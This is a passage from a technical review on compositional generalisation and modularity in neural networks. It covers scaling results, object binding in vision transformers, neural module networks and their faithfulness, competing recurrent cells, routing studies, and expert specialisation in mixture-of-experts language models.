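### Plain networks that learn to combine

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) report a more optimistic result for scale in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (the first version had a stronger title, *Scale leads to compositional generalization*). They trained fully connected networks, which have no slots or other built-in parts, on artificial tasks that each combine up to K of M building blocks. There are 560 ways to choose three blocks out of 16, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with K.

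In the main experiments, every building block is a matrix of numbers Θₖ. A task adds up its chosen matrices with strengths zₖ and uses the sum to turn an input x into an output:

output = Ω · ReLU(Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x)

where Ω is a fixed matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce this output for tasks it has never trained on. Its score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

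With 16 blocks and up to three per task, large enough networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on new tasks, depending on how the task was described. A list of the strengths and a short instruction in words both gave perfect scores. Networks given a few example inputs and outputs instead of a description scored 0.97. Scores rose with network size and the number of training tasks. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

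There is a theoretical reason why a plain network can manage this. Memorising every task would require a network that grows exponentially, but Redhardt and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed to combine the blocks correctly, for a given accuracy, grows only in proportion to M. The proof shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

Training must also include every block, and no group of blocks may appear only with each other. Breaking either rule harmed generalisation, as did having a few blocks that rarely appeared. Using some blocks more often than others was harmless as long as none was rare.

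This second rule explains most of the apparent conflict with Uselis and colleagues (2025). When all circles are red and no other shape is, "red" and "circle" form an isolated group, which the rule forbids. The two teams also added data in different ways. Redhardt and colleagues added new combinations, while Uselis and colleagues used four times as many images of the same combinations, and both found that variety is what matters.

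Some disagreement remains, because the image classifiers failed on new combinations with three values and k = 2, even though no group is isolated in that case. Covering the blocks in this way is therefore not always enough. Image classifiers also have a harder task, because they must find the properties in pixels, whereas Redhardt's networks receive information about which blocks to combine. Three values may also be too few for combining to be easier than memorising.

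The successful networks were partly readable, in that a linear probe could recover the strengths of the blocks from their activations. Networks where the probe was more accurate also handled new tasks better. Redhardt and colleagues found a weaker version of this relationship in four image generators, which they prompted with requests for pictures such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. The generators succeeded more often on the types of request whose elements a probe could recover more accurately. Across the four generators, probe accuracy accounted for 49 to 76% of the variation in success.

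So a model that generalises without built-in parts can still produce a description that people can recover. But to use the probe, people must specify the building blocks in advance. Nobody has a complete list of them for photographs, and Redhardt and colleagues note that it is equally hard to tell whether real data cover them well enough.

### Object binding in ordinary vision transformers

Slots keep each object's properties together by design. A vision transformer could do something similar if its patch features recorded which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested for this with a probe that receives two patch vectors, x and y, and computes

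P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

where W and b are learned and σ turns any number into a probability. They trained it on photographs with object outlines. Since most pairs of patches come from different objects, always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time.

| Model | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 86.7 |
| DINOv2, base | 87.5 |
| DINOv2, large | 90.2 |
| DINOv2, giant | 88.8 |
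| Trained on ImageNet labels, large | 84.2 |
| CLIP, large | 82.9 |
| MAE, large | 76.3 |

Models of the same size differed by up to 14 points depending on their training task, while the largest DINOv2 scored only about two points higher than the smallest. Binding therefore emerges without slots, but it depends mainly on the kind of training rather than on size.

Binding was strongest in the middle layers. In a test image with three red cars and a red boat, these layers distinguished the cars from each other, while the later layers increasingly grouped them together. This is consistent with how slots made from DINOv2's features tend to merge several people.

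To test whether the model uses this information, Li and colleagues (2025) took the part of each patch's vector that the probe relied on and shuffled it among the patches of an image. A retrained segmentation network then scored 28.2 instead of 35.1 at separating individual objects. Giving all patches of an object the same, correct binding signal raised the score to 37.0. The information is evidently useful for segmentation, though shuffling may have damaged other information too. Li and colleagues did not test whether the binding information helps with reasoning or new combinations.

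A preprint from October 2026 gives a less flattering picture of the same signal. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, points out that two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without ever linking distant ones. Singal measured how the probe's answer for patches of the same object changes with the distance d between them. It roughly follows

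P(same object) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, λ was about 5.5 patches on COCO, so the part that depends on distance halves about every four patches. The average probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. At that distance, the probe on average rates two parts of the same object as slightly more likely to belong to different objects than to the same one.

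As a result, the probe recognised 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6% on objects of 64 patches or more. It confused two objects of the same kind 12 to 13 points more often than two of different kinds. Simply comparing how similar the patches were gave a gap about half as large. Singal acknowledges that some decline with distance is expected, because neighbouring patches have similar features. The comparison across backbones also used only one layer and one probe per model.

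Both studies may be right, since average accuracy can be high even when results on large objects are poor. Neither study settles whether this kind of binding matters for answering questions. MAE had almost no detectable binding in either study, yet Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that MAE and DINOv2 performed best at question answering among the large pretrained models. A 15-layer reader may do its own grouping, in which case the binding happens outside the vision model, where this probe can't detect it.

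Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that better training could strengthen binding enough to make separate slot modules unnecessary. That may work for performance, but a binding probe only tests whether two patches at a time belong to the same object, so it doesn't give a single vector for the red cube that a person could read or edit.

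## Networks that select among specialised modules

In the question-answering tests of slots, an ordinary transformer read the slots and chose the answer. Even with perfect slots, nobody could identify which part of that transformer finds the purple cube or which part compares materials. Modular networks are meant to handle each of these steps in a separate module, so that a person can follow how the network reaches an answer. Most direct tests of this idea date from 2015 to 2022 and used networks that are tiny by current standards.

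### One question, five modules

In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) assembled a new network for each question from a shared set of modules. One example question is "Is there a red shape above a circle?"

A standard grammar parser first works out how the words depend on each other. Simple rules then drop words such as "a" and turn the rest into a nested expression, roughly is(red, above(circle)). Further rules turn the expression into a layout, which specifies which modules to use and how to connect them. The innermost terms become "attend" modules. A term with one input becomes a "re-attend" module, and a term with two inputs becomes a "combine" module. The outermost term becomes a "measure" module for yes-or-no questions and a "classify" module for all others.

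The modules mostly pass each other attention maps, grids with one number for each place in the image. Suppose the image is a column of three cells, with a red square at the top, a green circle in the middle and a red triangle at the bottom. In the ideal case, the maps look like this:

| Module | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| attend[circle] | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| re-attend[above], applied to the circle's map | 1 | 0 | 0 |
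| combine[and], applied to the maps for "red" and "above" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The module measure[is] receives only the last map and outputs "yes" because the map isn't empty. The maps show why the red triangle has no effect. If the network wrongly output "no", they would also show whether it had failed to find the circle or shifted the attention the wrong way.

Module names such as attend[red] are only labels. Training adjusts all the modules together to produce correct answers, without directly training attend[red] to detect red. The module should learn to do so because every question that mentions red uses the same weights.

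Andreas and colleagues tested this on 244 questions about simple arrangements of coloured shapes. The modular network answered 90.6% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a network without modules and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. It still answered 89.7% of six-module questions correctly when none were in its training set, so it could use familiar modules in longer layouts than it had trained on.

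On questions about photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7%, while a recurrent network that received only the question scored 48.8%. The full system averaged the predictions of the two and reached 54.8%, about one point more than an earlier model without modules. Adding the question network makes the answers harder to trace, because it can supply "brown" for the colour of a bear whatever the image shows, and the layout doesn't show when this has happened.

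The parser was another weak point. For example, it reduced "Are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" to be(people, likely). *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) reports that it often failed completely on CLEVR's longer questions and fell back on a default layout unrelated to the question. Later systems therefore learned to choose the layout. *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* (2016) trained the choice of layout together with the modules, and *Learning to Reason* (2017) trained a network to predict the layout from the question.

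### How the layout affects new combinations

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested how much generalisation depends on the layout of the modules. Each image contains five letters or digits, and each question asks whether one character, X, is left of, right of, above or below another, Y. With 36 characters, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each X is paired with only one Y in training, so a model trains on 144 questions and must answer the other 4,896. Every version has one million training examples.

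They connected the same three modules in two ways. In the tree layout, one module receives the image and the word X, another receives the image and the word Y, and the third combines their outputs to check the relation between X and Y. In the chain layout, the image passes through the module for X, then the one for Y, then the one for the relation.

The tree was almost perfect even in the hardest version, where the chain did barely better than guessing. The chain still failed when each character had 18 partners in training. It had little difficulty when training covered all the pairs, so the task was not too hard for it. FiLM and MAC, two general-purpose models of the time, had error rates of 34.7% and 13.7% in the hardest version.

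A likely reason is that the chain's module for Y receives an image already processed for X, so it can learn a different way of finding Y for each X. In the tree, this module never receives X, so it has to find Y the same way every time.

The researchers had to know the task to choose the tree. To test whether a model could learn this choice through training, they had it learn the probability of using the tree instead of the chain. The table gives the results for the hardest version with two module designs, Find and Residual.

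| Starting probability of the tree | Find: final probability | Find: errors | Residual: final probability | Residual: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 47.5% | 0.08 | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.8% | 0.56 | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.4% | 0.96 | 0.2% |

Training reliably found the tree layout only when it started out strongly favouring that layout or, for one of the two designs, when it started with both layouts equally likely. Real questions allow far more than two layouts, so Bahdanau and colleagues consider even a starting probability of 0.1 for the right layout lucky.

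They also fixed the tree and let each module learn which words of the question to use. The average error rate was 27.2% in the hardest version, 2.8% with two partners per character and 0.2% with 18. So more varied training data reduced the need for a hand-made design, much as it reduced the need for slots in Kapl and colleagues' experiments.

In the hardest version, models generalised well only if the two object words went to different modules. With two partners, many models generalised well even though their modules mixed the words. So a modular network can correctly answer questions about new combinations without giving each module one clear role.

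### Do modules do what their names say?

A module called "find" may do something other than finding. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* by comparing each module's output with what a person would expect from its name. They call a network faithful if the two match.

In their visual task, a network decides whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images. "All the dogs are black" becomes the program

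equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The module find[dogs] should select every dog, and filter[black] should keep only the black ones. For each candidate box in the images, a module outputs the probability that the box belongs to its selection. Annotators drew the correct boxes for 536 examples. The faithfulness score, F1, combines the share of selected boxes that are correct with the share of correct boxes that the module selected. A perfect score is 1, but the candidate boxes limit the highest achievable score to 0.89. The researchers supplied correct programs, so parsing errors could not affect the result.

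In one example, the network correctly answered "false" for this sentence although find[dogs] had missed a dog. The find module had done some of the filtering meant for the filter module. Subramanian and colleagues identified two ways this can happen and designed a remedy for each.

The first cause is an overly flexible count module. If it receives the visual features of the boxes, it can find and filter objects itself, so the earlier modules don't need to learn their intended functions. One alternative adds up the probabilities of the boxes. Another, the graph counter, also accounts for overlapping boxes but has fewer than 300 weights.

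The other cause is that the underlying language-and-vision transformer mixes information between words. If the sentence mentions llamas that are eating, the vector for "llamas" may also contain "eating", so find[llamas] searches for llamas that are eating. Blanking out the words a module isn't supposed to use prevents this. The researchers also tried training "find" and "filter" beforehand on another dataset with labelled boxes.

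| Version | Correct answers (%) | Faithfulness (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer without modules | 71.7 | not applicable |
| Modules with flexible counter | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules with adding counter | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules with graph counter | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| Graph counter, modules trained beforehand | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Graph counter, trained beforehand, other words blanked out | 68.7 | 0.47 |

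The most accurate modular network was the least faithful. The remedies raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.47, still only about half the maximum possible, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Faithfulness was lowest for rare objects, with a score of 0.05 for safety pins compared with an average of 0.71 for find[dogs].

A person can trust the visible steps only if the steps determine the answer and each step means what its name suggests. The flexible counter can violate the first condition. In one example, "find" gave meaningless probabilities to most boxes, but the counter still returned the correct number, three. The adding counter meets the first condition for that step by design, because its count depends only on the probabilities. Yet faithfulness was only 0.28, because the probabilities of a wrong set of boxes can add up to a useful number. For example, twenty irrelevant boxes with a probability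 of 5% each together count as one object.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested questions about written passages, many of them about American football. Extra training on the correct output of some modules improved faithfulness. The error in the modules' outputs fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. In a version trained without example programs, they added a module that could skip all the steps and extract an answer directly. This raised the answer score from 60.8 to 63.5 but increased the modules' error from 6.9 to 9.5.

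Faithful modules did not generalise better in the visual task. The least faithful network tended to do best on longer programs, programs with more filters and new pairings of modules. The written task gave the opposite result. The network was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested on questions about minimums and "less than". Extra training on module outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3, but this training also gave the network more labelled data, so the gain may not come from faithfulness.

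A language model can now write such a program and call ready-made vision tools, such as an object detector, in place of trained modules. If a computer runs the program and returns its result unchanged, the program's visible steps determine the answer. If the language model instead writes the answer after receiving the tools' results, the answer may depend on the image or on general knowledge rather than on those results. One can test this by changing one tool's result and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Even when the program determines the answer, one of its tools may be a large model that answers questions about images. A program that passes the whole question to this tool has the same weakness as the module that extracts answers directly.

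### Cells that compete for input

Neural module networks require someone to specify each module's role in advance. *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2019) instead describes modules that learn their roles during training. The paper's motivating example is two balls that move independently except when they collide. This is close to Simon's near-decomposability, and the paper cites him.

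Their model consists of several recurrent cells, small networks that each carry a state from one time step to the next. Every cell k has its own weights and its own state hₖ. In each time step, the model goes through four stages:

1. Each cell compares a query computed from its state with the elements of the input and with an extra element made of zeros. A softmax turns the matches into shares of attention.
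2. The cells that give the least attention to the zero element become active. Their number is fixed in advance.
3. The active cells update their states from what they have read. All other states stay exactly as they were.
4. The active cells read from the states of all the cells, again by attention, and add the result to their own.

In symbols, an active cell computes

h̃ₖ = Dₖ(hₖ, what cell k read from the input)

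new hₖ = h̃ₖ + Σⱼ aₖⱼ vⱼ

where Dₖ is the cell's own update network, vⱼ is the content that cell j offers, and aₖⱼ is the attention that cell k pays to it.

The zero element always scores 0. Suppose the input has a single element, and three cells match it with scores of 2, 0.5 and −1. The first cell gives the input a share of e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and the others give it 0.62 and 0.27. If only two cells can be active at once, the third is inactive and its memory stays unchanged.

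Unlike a slot, a recurrent cell has its own weights, so it can keep the same role from one input to the next. But the role isn't labelled, so people have to work it out after training.

In one test, the model had to remember a short sequence of characters through 50 blank steps and then repeat it. With 200 blank steps, its error stayed at 0.00, while a standard recurrent network's rose to between 3.56 and 4.32 and a transformer's rose to 0.54. A model trained on scenes with four bouncing balls also predicted the movement of six to eight balls better than a standard recurrent network. Doubling the size of the standard network hardly changed the gap.

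Another test suggests that competition doesn't always help. The models learned to recognise digits in images of 14 by 14 pixels, reading one pixel at a time, and were then tested on larger images. The table gives the percentage of digits they recognised, averaged over three runs.

| Model | 16 by 16 | 19 by 19 | 24 by 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six cells, four active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| Six cells, five active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
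| Six cells, all active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The model clearly beat the transformer on the two larger sizes when four cells were active. It did worse on those sizes with five active cells than with all six, where the cells don't compete.

As evidence of specialisation, Goyal and colleagues show that a distinct set of cells is active during the blank steps of the memory task. This shows when a cell is active but not what it computes. *Transformers with Competitive Ensembles of Independent Mechanisms* (2021) later applied the same kind of competition to transformers by splitting their internal vectors and weights into separate mechanisms.

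### Learned routing and perfect routing

A modular network can do well for reasons unrelated to specialisation, such as being easier to train. To separate the two, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, created artificial data in which they knew the correct division of labour. In the simplest version, each example contains two numbers and a rule c, and the correct output is

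y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

Each rule has its own pair of coefficients α and β. The modular networks have as many modules as there are rules, and the output is the sum of the modules' outputs, weighted by how active each one is. The experimenters compared four designs:

- a single undivided network;
- a modular network that decides from the numbers and the rule how active each module is;
- a modular network that bases this decision on the rule alone;
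- a modular network with perfect routing, where the experimenters assign each rule to its own module.

They trained about 20,000 models on 2 to 32 rules, and measured two kinds of failure. Collapse means that some modules go unused. If R is the number of rules and p(m) is the share of the work done by module m, then

collapse = 1 − R · (smallest p(m))

Poor specialisation means that knowing which module is active reveals little about the rule. Mutual information I measures how much it does reveal, so one of their scores is

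mixing = 1 − I(module, rule) / log R

Both scores are 0 in the ideal case and 1 in the worst. With four equally common rules and four modules, they work out as follows:

| Routing | Collapse | Mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Modules chosen at random | 0 | 1 |
| One module unused, another handles two rules | 1 | 0.25 |

Perfect routing gave the best results in most comparisons, and its advantage grew with the number of rules. Modular networks that had to learn their routing usually beat the undivided network, but often only slightly. Their collapse and mixing got worse with more rules. With only a few rules, the undivided network did about as well and sometimes better.

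Even the network that based its routing on the rule alone, and so only had to learn which module to assign to each rule, fell well short of perfect specialisation. Distracting inputs are therefore unlikely to explain the failure. Training on the final answer doesn't reward a clean division of rules among modules strongly enough.

Mittal and colleagues suggest additional training pressures, such as one that spreads work evenly over the modules. Designers of mixture-of-experts language models, which route individual tokens, already use this kind of pressure. It can prevent collapse, but it does not guarantee specialisation, because random routing also spreads work evenly without any specialisation.

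These experiments tested unfamiliar conditions only by using larger numbers or longer sequences, not new combinations of rules. Perfect routing is also unavailable for real data, because nobody knows the rules that generated a photograph or a paragraph.

### When training finds the right modules

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, asked when a network can recover hidden modules from examples alone. A "teacher" network with known modules generates the tasks, and a "student" has to learn them. The student is a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. For each task, it mixes a stock of weight matrices Θ with task-specific strengths z:

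weights for the task = z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + …

With unlimited data, the student can provably recover the teacher's modules "up to linear transformation" without training on an exponential number of combinations of modules. In experiments with limited data, modular students handled new combinations, but undivided students did not.

The phrase "up to linear transformation" is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to read the modules. It allows the same kind of scrambling that Lachapelle and colleagues described for image models. If the student stores the sum and the difference of the teacher's modules Θ₁ and Θ₂, it can still produce the weights for every task:

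z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂)(Θ₁ + Θ₂) + ½(z₁ − z₂)(Θ₁ − Θ₂)

The student network generalises perfectly, but neither of its modules performs one of the teacher's two functions. Deleting either module would disrupt both functions.

Akram and Schug, who both contributed to this paper, later worked with Redhardt to study plain networks on tasks of the same additive form. Their largest plain networks achieved near-perfect scores, which weakens the case for modular designs.

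Modules do learn readable jobs when the designer's wiring matches the problem. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) trained networks on functions of the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

where χ, ψ₁ and ψ₂ each take one number. The modular network processed x₁ and x₂ in separate blocks before combining them. For a bell-shaped function, the blocks should compute squares of their inputs, and their outputs did follow quadratic curves. This network also generalised far beyond the range of its training data. As with the tree layout of Bahdanau and colleagues, people had supplied the right division in advance.

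Tasks performed in sequence seem harder to combine than tasks whose effects add together. *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, a preprint from October 2026, trained a hypernetwork on puzzles that transform a row of coloured cells. Training covered "mirror" and "fill" separately, and the test gave examples of "mirror" followed by "fill". The hypernetwork almost never produced an exactly correct solution to these combinations. Schug and colleagues' result gives no reason to expect success here, because it applies to additive mixtures of weights, and applying one transformation after another isn't a sum.

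Researchers have begun to ask the same question about step-by-step reasoning in language models. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) treats a chain of reasoning as a set of skills plus a routing mechanism that selects and reuses intermediate results. It gives conditions under which training can recover both the skills and the routing. Otherwise, a model may learn whole templates tied to the contexts where it learned them. The conditions are sufficient for recovery, but they don't show that existing language models contain reusable skills.

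### Modules inside ordinary networks

Networks without designed modules may still develop some during training. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), by Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, presents a way to find such modules by what the weights do instead of how they are connected. The method keeps a trained network's weights fixed and learns a mask that selects the weights needed for one job. Inverting the mask removes exactly those weights. If the network can then no longer do that job but can still do its others, the job depends on weights that the others don't need.

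This is a stronger test than grouping neurons by how strongly they are connected. Béna and Goodman showed experimentally that separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions. Csordás and colleagues found modules in typical networks, but these did not tend towards compositional solutions.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion with a similar technique. They broke vision and language tasks into subroutines and used pruning, which removes weights, to look for a subnetwork that performed each one. Models often had such subnetworks, and deleting one could leave the others working.

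The two findings are compatible. A network may keep separate weights for two subroutines and still fail to reuse those weights when the same subroutine is required in a new context. In that case, people could locate the parts, but the parts would not help the network handle new combinations.

Both methods require people to name a subroutine before looking for it. Learning a mask is also a form of training, so with millions of weights to choose from, it may assemble a subnetwork that does the job differently from the full network. Deleting the subnetwork and checking whether the full network can still do the job is therefore a better test than checking whether the subnetwork works alone.

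Transformers may also select operations without having separate modules. Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, rearrange the standard formula for attention. A layer has several heads, and each head h gives a share of attention aₕ to a pair of tokens and has its own weight matrix Wₕ. The operation that the layer applies to this pair is

a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + …

This is the same kind of mixture that the student networks used, with the heads' attention values in place of the strengths z. Schug and colleagues (2025) report that these short lists of attention values form a code that the network can recombine. They studied this with a symbolic version of Raven's matrices, puzzles in which a person finds the rules behind a grid of figures and fills in the last one. The code differs between pairs of tokens and mixes the heads in any proportion, so reading it means interpreting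 a list of numbers for each pair rather than checking which module was switched on.

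## What the experts in large language models specialise in

Anyone with access to a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model can list the experts that processed each token (a word or piece of a word) and the weight each one received. This list is much simpler to read than the codes that Schug and colleagues found in attention heads. But knowing that expert 57 processed a token explains something only if that expert has a role that can be described, and researchers disagree about whether experts have such roles.

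### How an MoE layer works

Each layer of a language model first moves information between tokens through attention and then processes each token separately in a feed-forward network. An MoE layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, the experts, in place of this single network, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, set out the steps. The router multiplies the token's hidden state h, the vector that enters the layer, by a learned matrix P with one row for each expert:

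g = P h

A softmax over all the experts turns the scores g into shares s, and the router keeps the k experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is the sum of their outputs, weighted by their shares:

y = Σᵢ sᵢ Eᵢ(h)  (sum over the k chosen experts i)

Suppose a layer has four experts, and a token gives them scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The shares are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k is 2, only the first two experts run, which saves the computation the other two would have needed. Many models then rescale the remaining shares to add up to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.

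Herbst and colleagues call MoE the dominant choice for scaling language models. A current example is Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about 35 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, as its name indicates. Each layer has 256 experts to choose from, according to *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026). The router picks eight for each token, and one further "shared" expert processes every token.

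The modern version of the design dates from 2017 and was built for efficiency. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) notes that some researchers also hoped it would make models easier to interpret. The formulas above do not reward a router for sorting tokens in a way that people would recognise.

### Keeping every expert in use

Routers are prone to the collapse that Mittal and colleagues measured in small networks, where some modules go unused. To prevent it, developers usually add a load-balancing loss. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2026), in *Beyond Routing*, use a common form of it. They add up the routing weight that each expert receives over a batch of inputs and penalise uneven totals:

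penalty = w · (standard deviation of the totals / mean of the totals)²

If four experts receive 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the weight, the term in brackets is 1.04 and its square is 1.08. If each receives 25%, the penalty is zero. The constant w sets how much balance counts compared with the model's main task.

Balancing the load across experts doesn't make them specialise, and it limits how narrow they can be. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token, so an expert with an average load processes one token in sixteen. Java code makes up far less than a sixteenth of ordinary text, so an expert that handles Java and has an average load must also process a lot of other text.

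### Early reports and what they counted

The first findings on specialisation conflicted. Wang and colleagues cite the reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, two openly released MoE models, as evidence that texts from different domains activate different experts. The developers of Mixtral, an earlier open model, found no obvious pattern by topic. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because Mixtral's training started from a dense model. Other researchers concluded that routing depends mostly on the token's identity.

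All these reports counted how often the router selects each expert for various texts. These counts show which inputs reach an expert, but not what the expert computes from them. Even if the inputs and the computation each have a clear pattern, one label may not describe both. Much of the later disagreement comes from studies that measured one and drew conclusions about the other.

### Why similar tokens reach the same experts

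The router's scores for two tokens differ by P(h₁ − h₂), so tokens with nearly identical hidden states receive nearly identical scores. Wang and colleagues confirmed this in five models. But tokens with different hidden states can also receive similar scores if those states differ mainly in directions that P ignores, and many pairs of very different tokens did receive similar scores. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states "both necessary and sufficient" for explaining similar expert use, but its plots support only "sufficient".

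On this account, experts' domain preferences need no special mechanism, because the router responds to differences already present in the model's hidden states. Wang and colleagues compared 100 passages from the web with 100 mathematical ones. Passages with more similar hidden states used more similar experts, and pairs with one passage from each collection tended to have the least similar hidden states.

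Load balancing can interfere with this. Suppose every hidden state contains the same component μ, so that h = μ + ξ, where only ξ differs between tokens. The shared component pushes all tokens towards the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified balancing loss, that the router must learn to give μ the same score for every expert. The component then has no effect on routing, because adding the same number to every score changes neither the shares nor the ranking.

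They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss, but none in Trinity Mini, which balances its experts without one. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss, because the two models were also trained with different algorithms and Trinity's hidden states did not become more alike in deeper layers in the first place.

Knowing that routing follows hidden states doesn't make routing easy to predict. Wang and colleagues ran solutions to 30 competition maths questions, written by 60 different models, through three MoE models. For each solution, they took the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of expert use, and measured how much these sets overlapped. Which model wrote a solution evidently mattered about as much as which question it answered. Solutions to the same question by two different models shared about 60% of these experts,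 about the same as solutions to different questions by a single model. Repeated attempts at one question by one model overlapped far more.

Testing experts only on prompts can also mislead. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated almost the same experts. When Wang and colleagues removed all but 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers, the model's prediction error rose by less than 10% on such prompts but substantially on text that included the model's answers. Prompts alone would therefore have made the removed experts look dispensable. The effect may be specific to models that reason in a fixed format, since ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't, showed nothing comparable.

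### The standing committee

Wang and colleagues summarise several studies in which a small group of experts received most of the routing weight in every domain, while the other experts responded more to particular domains. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), one of these studies, calls the group a "standing committee". Wang and colleagues suggest that its members respond to what all texts have in common, such as syntax.

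This would explain why one researcher can find domain experts in a model where another finds none. Every domain looks alike when researchers compare all the routing weight, because the total includes the committee's share. Researchers who look for the experts that differ most between domains find the ones outside the committee.

Tian and colleagues tested whether experts occupy separate regions of hidden-state space. For each expert, they found the main directions in which its tokens' hidden states vary. They then divided the distance between two experts' directions by the variation within a single expert's region. A ratio well above 1 would mean clear separation. Across six models the ratio ranged from 0.78 to 1.06, so the regions overlap heavily.

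The experts still weren't interchangeable. The chosen experts' directions captured a token's hidden state better than those of other sets with a similar load, for which the unexplained part was typically 28% larger. The router selects well among overlapping experts, which helps the model, but the overlap makes it hard to say where one expert's role ends.

### Many unrelated topics per expert

Lasy and colleagues asked whether the inputs that reach an expert are related. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so every expert has to handle several. An expert that handles anatomy and diseases could still be labelled "medicine". But an expert whose topics are unrelated resembles a polysemantic neuron. Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation.

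They give two reasons to expect experts to handle unrelated topics. Such topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert without interfering with each other, much as rare features can share dimensions. Load balancing may also contribute. If a training batch covers only a few topics, the load-balancing loss forces the router to spread each of them over many experts. The second reason looks weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of four million tokens should cover many topics, although some developers compute the loss on smaller portions of a batch.

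To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the hidden states into features, and for each expert found the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. They used a language model to describe each feature, then clustered the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups. An expert's 20 features should all fall into one group if the expert covers a single domain, and into about 16.6 groups on average if the features have nothing in common. The measured averages were 10.8 for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. One expert, for example, responded both to instructions in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

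These numbers clearly rule out one narrow topic per expert, but three details of the method affect how close experts come to a random mixture:

- Each feature could belong to only one expert. If two experts both handled medicine, they had to divide its features between them and fill their lists with less typical ones, which raises the count.
- With 50 groups, a broad domain such as programming may extend over several, so 1 is a very strict standard for a domain expert.
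- The figure of 16.6 assumes groups of equal size. Unequal groups would lower it and bring the measured values closer to chance.

The groups also reflect what a feature is about. An expert that closes brackets would have features from mathematics, programming and perhaps bibliographies, so it would look scattered by topic even though it performs a single function.

### Selection is not contribution

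An expert can process a token and add almost nothing useful. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, therefore trained sparse autoencoders on what the experts produce together, the layer output y. Since y is a weighted sum, the strength f of an active feature divides exactly among the experts:

f = Σⱼ sⱼ (w · uⱼ) + b

Here uⱼ is the output of expert j, sⱼ is its routing weight, w is the direction in which the autoencoder reads the feature, and b is a constant. Suppose one expert has a routing weight of 0.2 and an output that matches the feature with a strength of 10, while another has a weight of 0.3 and a match of 1. The first contributes 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the second 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so the first supplies 87% of the total even though its routing weight is lower.

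Zhuo and colleagues measured how much each expert contributed to each feature in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In layer 30, the expert with the highest routing weight had an average weight of 0.23, but the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of it on average. They define an expert as dominating a feature if its average share is at least 20%. Between 57% and 62% of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, and most of the rest had two. About 40% of expert pairs had no feature that both dominated.

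GPT-5.5 described samples of these features, and its descriptions for most experts centred on a few themes. The features dominated by one expert in layer 30 were mainly about Java and Android programming, while another expert's were about the front end of websites and a third's were about geography and weather. Geometry had a different expert from arithmetic and polynomials. People who look only for a "code expert" or a "maths expert" would miss these divisions.

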